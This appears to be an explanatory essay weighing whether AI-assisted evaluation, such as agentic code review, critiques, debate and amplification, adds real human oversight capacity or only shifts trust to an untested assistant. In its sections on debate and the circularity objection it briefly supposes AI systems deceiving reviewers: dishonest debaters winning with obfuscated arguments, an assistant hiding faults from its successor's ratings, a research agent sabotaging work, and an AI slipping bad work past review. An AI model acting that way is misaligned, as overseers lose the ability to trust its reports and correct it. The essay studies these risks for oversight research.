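# Does AI-Assisted Evaluation Expand Human Oversight of AI, or Only the Number of Approvals?

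## What AI-assisted evaluation is and what counts as oversight capacity

In AI-assisted evaluation, a person judges an AI system's output with help from another AI, which may summarise the output, check it, list its flaws or argue about it. AI companies use it on their own models, software teams use it to review code, and researchers have tried it on fact-checking and court filings. It exists because AI systems now write more than people can read. Some researchers hold that it lets people oversee more AI output than they could alone. Others hold that it only lets people approve more output while trusting a second AI that nobody has tested.

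### A review and its parts

Code review is a clear example of AI-assisted evaluation. A coding agent, which is an AI system that writes and runs code on its own, proposes a change to a company's software, and an engineer decides whether to merge it into the shared codebase. Other AI agents check the change before the engineer reads it. *Code Review*, the documentation for a tool from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the steps. Several agents read the change and the code around it, each looking for a different type of fault. A verification step then checks the possible faults against how the code behaves and removes false alarms. The engineer receives a summary and the remaining faults, ranked by severity and attached to the relevant lines. One example entry describes a token refresh that races with a logout and leaves stale sessions active. The tool does not approve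 or block changes. The engineer reads the summary and the list of faults, may or may not open the code, and then merges the change or sends it back.

The coding agent is the system under review. The agents that wrote the summary and the list of faults together act as the assistant, the engineer is the human reviewer, and the decision is whether to merge. The list of faults is a critique, the usual name for a written account of what is wrong with an output.

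Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announces the tool, describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly. The tool marked the change critical because it would have broken authentication for the whole service. It was fixed before the merge, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone. Companies choose successes like this for announcements, and missed flaws rarely get written up the same way. When the tool finds nothing, the engineer sees the same "no issues" notice whether the change is sound or the agents overlooked a fault.

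*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rater assistance, in which AI helps a person judge, from hybridization, in which people and AI raters judge separately and a rule, such as one based on the AI's own confidence, decides whose verdict counts. Hybridization alone gives the person no help with judging, so AI-assisted evaluation in the strict sense means rater assistance.

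### Why people judge AI output, and why they fall behind

Developers train AI systems on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to many such choices. The usual assumption, given in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a score *s* and the chance that the person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂). Further training makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring answers. If people regularly prefer fluent wrong answers to clumsy right ones, the fluent wrong answers get higher scores and the model learns to write more like them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, OpenAI,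 2024) calls RLHF "fundamentally limited by the capacity of humans to correctly evaluate model output".

Humans also act as gatekeepers, both for merging individual code changes and for decisions about whole models. Outside bodies take part in some of these decisions. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assessed Anthropic's risk report on its Opus 4.6 model. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR pointed to the difficulty of getting calibrated answers from staff surveys like those in the report. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16, 2026 with four independent assessors, who will examine models during training and internal use.

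The amount of material awaiting approval has grown much faster than the number of people who can read it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude, though the company adds that lines of code overstate the real gain. Futurism's *The Effects of AI-Generated Code Tearing Through Corporations* relays an account of a financial firm whose code output rose tenfold, leaving a million lines awaiting review, though the source heads a security company that works with the firm. Outside software, Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, notes that patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, a surge that the trade press linked to AI drafting.

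People who review AI work may face two different problems: the work may become too hard for them, or there may be too much of it. Researchers have used the phrase "scalable oversight" for both. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The phrase could also mean spreading oversight across a great many items, so Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight". In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before difficulty does. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". His comment describes only one person's habits, but an engineer who has stopped reading code he could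 easily understand has a problem of volume.

### Capacity and throughput

Oversight capacity is the amount of AI output per unit of time that people can judge to a stated standard of error detection. Apparent throughput is the number of outputs that people review or approve, whatever the quality of the review, and it is easy to count. For instance, the dashboard of Anthropic's tool shows the number of changes reviewed each day, the weekly cost, and the number of comments resolved because a developer dealt with the issue. It doesn't show how many flaws both the tool and the engineer missed, which nobody could count without a separate investigation.

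The definition of capacity depends mainly on the stated standard. Naito writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time one output takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers either skip items or skim them. As evidence of skimming, Naito cites research on patent examiners, which found that promotions cutting the hours per application led to less searching, more grants and grants of lower average validity. Counting only finished applications would not have revealed these problems.

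A small difference in the system under review can also greatly affect how much work people must do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use "oversight capacity" more broadly, to mean the ability to achieve oversight, including expertise, staff and monitoring tools. They distinguish it from the oversight that an organisation actually achieves, since a firm may have able reviewers but not use them, whether to save money or through neglect. They call the shortfall between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved the "oversight gap". Unlike a rate of items per week, these terms make clear that AI can widen the gap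 by producing more work that needs review, even while it helps the reviewers.

### What a review can yield

A review produces a correct verdict when the reviewer approves a sound item or rejects a flawed one. Checking this requires ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the reviewer and the assistant. When most items are sound, a reviewer who approves everything will be right most of the time.

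A verdict is justified if its grounds would probably have been different had the item been flawed. An engineer who ran a test that a faulty version would have failed has such grounds. So, arguably, does an engineer who relied on an assistant with a known and high detection rate for that kind of fault. Lawyers already accept something similar when software sorts a fixed set of documents by relevance, because they can measure recall (the share of the relevant documents that the software found) and precision (the share of its selections that were relevant). *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that this method does not carry over to a brief drafted by an AI, because a single brief is not a sample from a known population. That objection is strong for a single document but weaker for a tool that reviews thousands of similar code changes, since a firm can at least estimate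 how often the tool misses a given type of fault.

Finally, a review may leave the reviewer understanding what the item does, why it has this design and how it could fail. An unaided check tests for this by having the reviewer answer questions without AI help. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding a process and having informed control over it. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless. They point out that in work Anthropic classifies as led by Claude, the human supervises, corrects course and approves, none of which requires understanding the result.

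Any of these outcomes can occur without the others. An engineer who approves a sound change without reading it has given a correct verdict without justification or understanding. Another who has studied a change closely and can explain every line may still approve it wrongly, because the fault lies in how another service will use it. So when two researchers disagree about whether a review succeeded, it helps to ask which outcome each has in mind.

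### Forty hours of review

Throughput and capacity can diverge widely, as an example with made-up figures shows. A reviewer working alone for 40 hours a week spends an hour on each item, so they review 40 items and catch 80% of the serious flaws. With an assistant, the reviewer spends six minutes on each item and reviews 400.

What the reviewer catches now depends on *r*, the share of serious flaws that the assistant flags. If the assistant flags a real flaw, the reviewer confirms it 95% of the time. If the assistant misses it, the reviewer finds it in six minutes only 5% of the time. The detection rate is

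r × 0.95 + (1 − r) × 0.05.

At r = 0.7 this is 0.665 + 0.015, or 68%, which is below the reviewer's old standard. At r = 0.9 it is 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%, which is above it. The two standards are equal at r ≈ 0.83. Suppose also that one item in ten contains a serious flaw, and that the reviewer has every detected flaw repaired and then approves the item.

| | Unaided | Assistant, r = 0.7 | Assistant, r = 0.9 |
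|---|---|---|---|
| Items approved | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 68% | 86% |
| Flawed items | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Flaws caught | 3.2 | 27.2 | 34.4 |
| Flaws missed | 0.8 | 12.8 | 5.6 |

The reviewer gives 400 approvals with either assistant. The better one raises the reviewer's capacity at the 80% standard tenfold, but none of the six-minute reviews done with the worse one meets that standard.

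The firm cannot work out *r* from the number of flaws it catches, because it does not know how many flaws there were. An assistant with r = 0.7 yields about 27 catches if 10% of items are flawed, and an assistant with r = 0.9 also yields about 27 if 8% are. To tell the two apart, the firm has to measure *r*, most directly by putting flaws into items on purpose (seeded errors) and counting how many the assistant flags. With 50 seeded errors, one would expect about 35 flags if r = 0.7 and 45 if r = 0.9, a difference that chance would seldom hide. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI saves, warns that planted defects can overstate detection, so a good score on them is weaker evidence than a good score on natural errors.

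Published figures give only a rough idea of *r* in practice. According to Anthropic's announcement, engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as wrong, but that measures precision and doesn't count faults the tool never flagged. The company's retrospective analysis, which comes closer to measuring *r*, found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Putting a third into the formula gives a detection rate of 35%. That is probably too low, since these bugs had already got past the company's engineers and were presumably harder to spot than most.

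The example also assumes the human's numbers. The 5% chance of finding an unflagged flaw may be realistic, because some flaws leave no trace in the output. *From Process to Evidence* gives the case of a legal draft that omits a controlling precedent, which a reviewer can discover only by redoing the research. A reviewer's confidence is also a poor guide to whether the work is sound. In an experiment described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a specific fault. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error review in the US food-assistance programme, shows why the unflagged cases matter. When its AI flagged 60% of the detectable errors, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions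 to the target, and adding ordinary review raised that number to 25.

The tenfold speed-up is also generous. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of rulings against defendants who do not respond to a lawsuit, an assistant cut review time by 24% to 34% and raised accuracy. Forty hours would then cover about 53 to 61 items. That is a gain in capacity by the definition above, but a much smaller one than in most forecasts of AI-assisted oversight.

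Whether the weaker assistant does harm also depends on what would otherwise have happened to the other 360 items. If they would have waited for a proper review, using the assistant raises the number of flaws that get through from 0.8 to 12.8. If they would have shipped unread, the unaided reviewer would have stopped only 3.2 of the 40 flaws, and the weaker assistant is a large improvement.

### Where the positions part

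Some people think AI assistance adds oversight capacity because a person with a fallible assistant can judge more items, and judge them better, than either could alone. Others think it only shifts trust to the assistant, so that a person who relies on an unverified assistant approves work that nobody has reviewed. A third group would accept tested reliability in place of human understanding. They think a checking process with a measured error rate is reason enough to rely on an output, whether or not anyone can explain it.

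The 2022 paper on scalable oversight found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better on two question-answering tests than either the model alone or the same people without help. But Naito raises the circularity objection, which holds that using AI to check AI presupposes the trustworthiness it is meant to establish, because a probabilistic verifier also needs verifying. The case for tested reliability can draw on a comparison from Chan and colleagues, who note that higher-level programming languages let developers write more complex software than they could in assembly code. They add that this software still behaves roughly as intended, although compilers do have rare bugs.

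Much of the disagreement is about whether reviewers catch more errors when an AI supplies the critique, whether they reach better verdicts in a debate, where two AI systems argue opposing answers before a less capable judge, and how often they overrely on the assistant, accepting its view when it is wrong. The value of *r* also depends on whether the assistant tends to miss the flaws that the system under review tends to make, and a value measured this year may not hold for next year's systems. Some proposals would let AI development go no faster than people can oversee it, but no one can put a number on that pace without answers to these questions.

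Better measurement would not settle every disagreement about what counts as oversight. Someone who wants correct verdicts will be content with a high detection rate, while someone who wants justified verdicts will ask who measured that rate and on what. Someone who thinks oversight requires understanding could accept every figure in the r = 0.9 column and still object that six minutes is too short to understand anything.

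## The case that AI assistance adds real oversight capacity

The argument that AI assistance adds real oversight capacity goes back to three 2018 papers on training AI systems for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described a method in which a person answers hard questions with help from copies of the AI in training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggested that people use the agents they have already trained to help evaluate the next ones. Samuel Bowman, who led the 2022 experiments with an unreliable chat assistant, and Google DeepMind's amplified-oversight team have since tested parts of the idea with human participants.

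Proponents argue that people can often check work they could not produce, and can split a judgment that is too hard into easier ones. They also argue that two AI systems with opposing interests will tend to expose each other's false claims. In their view, even where assistance does not let reviewers make judgments that were beyond them, it can increase their accuracy for each hour of work.

### Checking and producing

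Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", where "easier" can mean less labour or fewer insights. A person who could never program a robot to do a backflip can see whether it landed one, and anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two. If they are right, people can train systems to do things that they cannot do themselves. Working out which moves won a game of Go is difficult, but a person can reward only the win and leave the system to work out which moves led to it.

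Leike and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions are an exception. Judging whether "yes" is the right answer to "Is this bridge design safe?" takes about as much work as answering the question. They reply that the person can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to write.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that flaws in hard, ill-specified work are not easy to see. Sudoku has rules that define a mistake, but a security design or a research plan does not, and a reviewer who has never seen a certain kind of flaw will not look for it. Some of the optimists' own examples support him. Irving and colleagues point out that only a player of about the same strength as AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program, can judge its moves. Christiano and colleagues mention economic policy, which people can perhaps judge after several years of growth figures,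 far too late to be much use in training.

One argument for AI assistance is that the reviewer does not have to find flaws alone. A reviewer may read past a missing permission check ten times and still see the problem at once when someone points to the line. Another is that the reviewer only has to judge how good the proposed answer is, which takes less knowledge than identifying the best one. Both arguments are reasonable for code and many factual questions, but they depend on an assistant that can find the flaw and has some reason to report it. They also apply poorly to work where nobody can say what a good result would look like.

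### Splitting a hard judgment into easier ones

Christiano and colleagues propose a method called iterated amplification. Suppose a person has to name the largest risks in a hundred-page design document but has no time to read it. The person asks several copies of an AI smaller questions, such as which outside services the design depends on and what happens when each one fails, and then combines the answers. The AI then trains to predict the combined answer without the intermediate questions. The person can now ask copies of the improved AI harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

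The AI starts by answering at random, so it gives the person no useful help and learns only what the person can answer alone. Its simple answers then help the person with slightly harder questions. At every stage, the person working with copies of the AI should do a little better than one copy alone, which gives the AI something to learn from. If each question splits into five and the process goes four levels deep, one answer represents 5⁴ = 625 small ones, though nobody handled more than five at a time.

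The person spends their time showing how to split questions. A second model learns to imitate these choices and then produces most of the training data. In tests on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, the AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of example splits, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers.

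These results suggest that the training loop is stable. But a hand-written program split up the questions, and Christiano and colleagues say the tests don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The finished AI also discards the tree of smaller questions and may reach its answers quite differently, so someone who receives the final answer has no chain of small judgments to inspect.

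Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, uses AI helpers for evaluation. It builds on the kind of reward model that RLHF uses. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the first agent learns from human feedback alone, and each trained agent then helps people give feedback on its successor. For instance, a person judging an AI that writes whole software systems might use two agents they had already trained on work that was easier to judge, one to write tests and the other to trace where customer data goes.

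This approach works only if checking is easier than producing at every level, and an agent that learned to hide a certain kind of fault could pass that fault into the next agent's ratings. For those who think assistance only moves trust, the main question is how far trust in the lowest level can extend. Leike and colleagues do not claim to have settled it, and they describe their proposal as a research direction that is not guaranteed to succeed.

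### Debate between two systems

Debate gives each AI system a reason to point out the other's faults. In the simplest version, two systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true, useful information. That system wins and the other loses, and training pushes both to win more often.

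Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing to add that it expects to change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration, on the theory that a strong opponent would have attacked any weaker point.

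All of this depends on the paper's central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question, but they support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

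With one adviser, the judge can decide the problems in the class NP, in which every "yes" has a proof short enough to check in polynomial time. The adviser supplies a proof *x* for the question *q*, and the judge checks it:

∃x H(q, x) = 1 (there is some x that the judge accepts).

If an opponent may answer with *y*, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 (there is some x that the judge accepts whatever the reply y).

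Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, as long as both sides play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most experts believe it includes much more, though nobody has proved that. To prove that Black can force a win in a long game of Go on a large board, an adviser would have to cover every possible reply by White, which is generally far too much to write down. But two strong players can play the game out, and a beginner can judge the result by counting the score.

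Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many primes there are in a range, which works the same way on a small scale. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The rules require her to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is false, and Bob picks a false one. Alice then has to split that half, and so on.

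| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

After seven splits, Alice claims that 99 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 9 × 11. The judge has done seven additions and checked one number. For a range of a million numbers, 20 splits would be enough.

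The 2018 paper also tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it. A debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not falsify one. Debate in general works only if debaters cannot falsify the evidence they reveal.

Debate is mainly a training method. Irving and colleagues say that once training has finished, the system can simply state its answer without a debate. They also expect a model of the judge to decide most of the training debates, because human time is expensive. People who use the finished system would therefore be relying on earlier oversight of a sample of cases.

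### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half of the range to attack, but real debaters may not know where to attack an argument. Around 2020 Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, ran debates between people about physics problems, before a judge who did not know the answers. Irving described the experiments in an interview that Tom Reed recorded for 80,000 Hours on June 29, 2026. Barnes fixed several weaknesses in the rules, then got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a flaw neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that an honest opponent ought to be able to point to it.

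Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and factoring is an example. Take a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no one knows a fast way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains an actual factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which one to challenge.

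*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had earlier addressed a related weakness. The 2018 theory allowed the honest debater to simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. In the 2023 protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially more. However, a debater must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, which for a code change would mean documenting how and why every piece works.

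Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to avoid that problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each is true instead of finding the flaw. Alice then chooses one of the probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. She earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about the direction, and loses the same amount if she is wrong. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

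In the factoring example, suppose Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Bob can give her main claim a probability near zero and still say that each of her ten smaller claims, that a given range contains no factor, is 90% likely to be true. If Alice says 90% is too low, she gains 10 points when the range she picked is empty, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 90 points otherwise. On average she gains nothing, so she has no reason to make the false claim.

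The guarantee needs several assumptions. An honest Alice must know the right answer to every smaller claim she might have to defend. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims do not overturn the conclusion. If each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to fail before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps, all necessary, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error at each step could be enough to invalidate the proof.

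The protocol rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but some sound work would fail review. The paper suggests handling mathematical claims separately, with proofs that a computer can check. The computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is 512 for three claims and over a billion for ten, so Alice can split a problem only a few ways at a time. The result also holds only on average, so the judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate.

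The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. Irving, a co-author, still said of obfuscated arguments in the 2026 interview, "We don't have a good solution to this problem". Even a correct theorem would not show that training can find the honest strategy. Resolution, the research non-profit that Irving co-founded in 2026, said in its founding announcement that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach the safe outcomes the theory describes.

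A full safety argument needs more than this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The argument that the agent is safe needs four claims: that it has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest once deployed, and that its setting can tolerate some errors. The complexity results mainly concern the second claim.

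### More accuracy for each hour

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much of a debate the judge has to read. In its construction, Alice writes down every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that step. For a computation with *s* steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. With about a million steps, that is 20 bits to find the disputed step and 3 to check it. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit.

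The result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and that Bob can therefore always find the mistake, an assumption that fails in the obfuscated arguments problem. It also measures how many bits the judge reads, not how long the judge needs to understand them. A person checking one line of an unfamiliar program may need an hour to understand its purpose. Still, the result shows that the amount a judge must read does not have to grow in proportion to the work under review.

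A more modest version of the case does not depend on debate working. An expert could understand most of what AI systems now produce, given enough time to read the code, run the tests and go through the record of what the agent did. Reviewers do not have that much time, so an assistant helps if it lets them catch more flaws in the same hours, or the same number in fewer. Experiments with AI critiques and with human judges of debates can test whether it does for particular tasks.

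If future models learn more from each human judgment, developers might do better to spend people's time on a few thousand careful judgments than on millions of quick ones. Delay also matters, because an agent that waits two days for an accurate review does no work in the meantime, and its owner will be tempted to skip the review.

Google DeepMind's work on amplified oversight fits this version best. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the team's research, Bridgers (2024) said that human supervision should improve as models do, and that a rater with an assistant should judge better than either alone. The team chose fact-checking as its test case, with raters weaker than the assistant and an assistant weaker than expert fact-checkers. It aimed to bring the raters up to expert level. Bridgers also warned that a gain in average accuracy can hide losses on the items the assistant gets wrong.

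Rishub Jain, who led the DeepMind study of human and AI raters, has since left Google to start a non-profit, Sampura Research. According to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*, Sampura has raised $6.5 million to build a human-AI "judge" that might, for example, call on a person when its AI's confidence is low. Sampura plans to publish a leaderboard comparing this hybrid with AI-only judges and with human reviewers, which would show where human time adds the most.

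How far the modest version can go depends on how long experts can still eventually understand the work AI systems produce. Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that safeguards can evolve "incrementally with our models". Irving, who is less confident, told Reed that the AI companies' mixture of scalable oversight, character training and monitoring could work, but that he knows of no strong argument that it will. He expects a sharp change when systems pass human ability, because the systems people have trained and tested so far have been weaker than humans in many ways.

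## The case that AI assistance only moves trust

Sceptics of AI assistance mostly accept that an assistant can find real flaws, but they doubt the approvals people give when it finds none. The circularity objection is that the person has no better grounds for trusting the assistant than for trusting the system under review. Other sceptics worry that reviewers will lose their skills once an assistant does most of the reviewing. Some also argue that assistance hides the point at which people stop following the work, because unreviewed items no longer pile up as a warning.

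### The circularity objection

Suppose that A is the system under review and B is the assistant. The objection runs as follows.

1. People use B because they cannot judge A's output themselves.
2. B's help is worth something only if B is reliable and honest on exactly those outputs.
3. People cannot judge whether B is reliable and honest on those outputs either.

A person who approves AI A's output because AI B endorsed it does not know whether the output is sound, and has only moved their trust from A to B. Adding a third AI to check B raises the same question about the third AI, and about every AI added after it.

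John Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) makes a version of this argument. The title comes from a joke by James Mickens, who compared using software to correct faulty hardware to "asking Godzilla to prevent Mega-Godzilla from terrorizing Japan". Wentworth applies the comparison to plans in which one AI oversees another, two AIs debate, or a roughly aligned AI helps build its successor. He thinks such plans are brittle because something unforeseen always goes wrong, and people cannot correct it when they asked for AI help precisely where they could not notice problems themselves. Fixing the known failure modes does not reassure him, since he expects the fatal one to be missing from the list.

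### Too hard to judge, or too much to judge

The claim that people cannot judge A's output is true when the work is too hard for them, but not when there is just too much of it to review. An engineer with 400 code changes to approve this week can test the assistant by reviewing a random few in full and comparing their verdicts with the assistant's.

The test is slow, though. With the made-up figures used earlier, an unaided review takes an hour and one change in ten has a serious flaw. Ten full reviews a week would use a quarter of the engineer's time, displace 100 assisted reviews, and find about one flawed change. Scoring the assistant on fifty natural flaws would take about a year, and by then the company would probably have replaced it. The engineer also misses one flaw in five when working alone, so flaws that both the engineer and the assistant miss are never counted. Seeding errors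 is faster but measures a somewhat different thing.

When work is too hard for people to evaluate on their own, they can still check, at least in part, the flaws B reports, because a flaw is easier to recognise once someone has pointed to it. If B reports nothing, they have nothing to check. The circularity objection is therefore weak when B reports a flaw but strong when it reports none, and most approvals in ordinary work are based on B reporting none.

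### Help from an imperfect assistant

B can be useful without being reliable on every case. Several people who build dependable computer systems made this point in their replies to *Godzilla Strategies*. Servers use memory that corrects its own errors, and phones contain a watchdog, a small processor that restarts the main one when it freezes. Some safety-critical machines run three computers and act only if all three agree. One of the people who replied calculated that if A's output is flawed 10% of the time and B misses 20% of flaws, only 2% of outputs are flawed and still get through.

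The multiplication is valid only if B's 20% miss rate holds for the flaws A makes. If B misses 80% of those because the two models have the same blind spots, the combined failure rate is 8%. Another replier pointed out that engineers have this problem too. Hard drives from one batch tend to fail together, and a checksum, a short code that reveals accidental changes to data, gives no protection against someone who alters the data on purpose. An AI trying to get bad work past review would be more like that person than like a failing drive. Wentworth answered that engineers trust error-correcting codes because a mature theory lets them prove which errors the codes catch. He wrote that with a theory that solid for AI, he would be "a hell of a lot more optimistic" about having one AI oversee another.

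A different reply tried to make the overseer harmless by supposing that B can only shut A down. If B works, it prevents a disaster, and if it fails, people are no worse off than without it. The replier admitted one exception, that people might overestimate the protection and take more risks. This exception is close to the normal case in AI-assisted review, because a reviewer who spends six minutes on an item instead of an hour has already taken that extra risk.

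### Where the regress stops

The chain of checkers can end in three ways. The most secure is an answer that people can check without B. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do scientific research (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), ranks fields by the strength of such checks. Formal mathematics ranks highest because a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a proof, accepts or rejects the work regardless of any AI's judgment. Executable tests and physical experiments come next. Fields where a model's opinion of the work is the main evidence rank lowest. ChemCrow's developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct results from flawed ones when it graded the output of their chemistry agent.

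Outside checks are much rarer than the technology allows. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Even strong checks leave something for people to judge. A proof assistant confirms that a theorem follows, but a person still has to confirm that it is the theorem they wanted. Tests cover only what their author thought of, and if B wrote the tests, the reviewer is trusting B again. Naito limits his argument to fields where a machine cannot establish correctness.

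The chain could also end with an incentive that makes B report truthfully. Debate is the most developed proposal for this, but someone replying to Wentworth made a more general case from everyday life. Customers do better when firms compete for them, small states do better when several great powers court them, and science that refutes false claims serves the public better than a monopoly on expertise. In each case the weaker party gets good information without being able to produce it. Wentworth replied that this works only while the competitors need the weaker party's approval, and that AI systems somewhat past human level would have little need for it.

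His reply has less force against present-day review, since people still decide which changes a company merges and which answers earn a reward in training. But an incentive to win a person's approval encourages truthfulness only when that person can follow the exchange well enough to punish a lie. This can fail even when both sides are trying hard to win, because neither side can locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

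People could also use a weaker model as B and trust it for other reasons, such as that it seems incapable of planning a deception or that they have used it for years. One commenter imagined Tokyo starting with an ordinary policeman, who helps train a slightly stronger one, and so on, until one of them warns that the next recruit would be a monster. Wentworth thought that a hundred links would only add places for the chain to break. The commenter proposed many interlocking chains, so that one break would not matter. This again assumes that the chains do not all break for the same reason.

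A model weak enough to trust may also be too weak to find a stronger model's mistakes. In *Utilizing AI for Alignment*, Eli reports an informal conversation with Wentworth in which Eli suggested that AIs too weak to be dangerous could plausibly do half the work of alignment research. Wentworth answered that this would only double productivity, and that people would either solve the problem or miss by a factor of more than ten. Eli largely agreed, but thought it possible, at less than even odds, that weak AIs could do 90% of the work, which would be a tenfold gain. Reviewers face a similar tradeoff, because a weak assistant that does half the checking is easier to trust but leaves them with the other half.

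### The client who cannot tell

In the discussion, Wentworth conceded that AIs serving as a person's research assistants are "basically not a Godzilla plan", because the human in the loop can notice when something goes wrong. Most AI-assisted evaluation has a human in the loop, so by his reasoning his objection depends on how much that human can notice.

He took up that question a year later in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). The essay begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain why this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who hand over work they do not understand are in the client's position. They ask incoherent questions, misread the answers, and cannot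 tell a real expert from a confident fraud.

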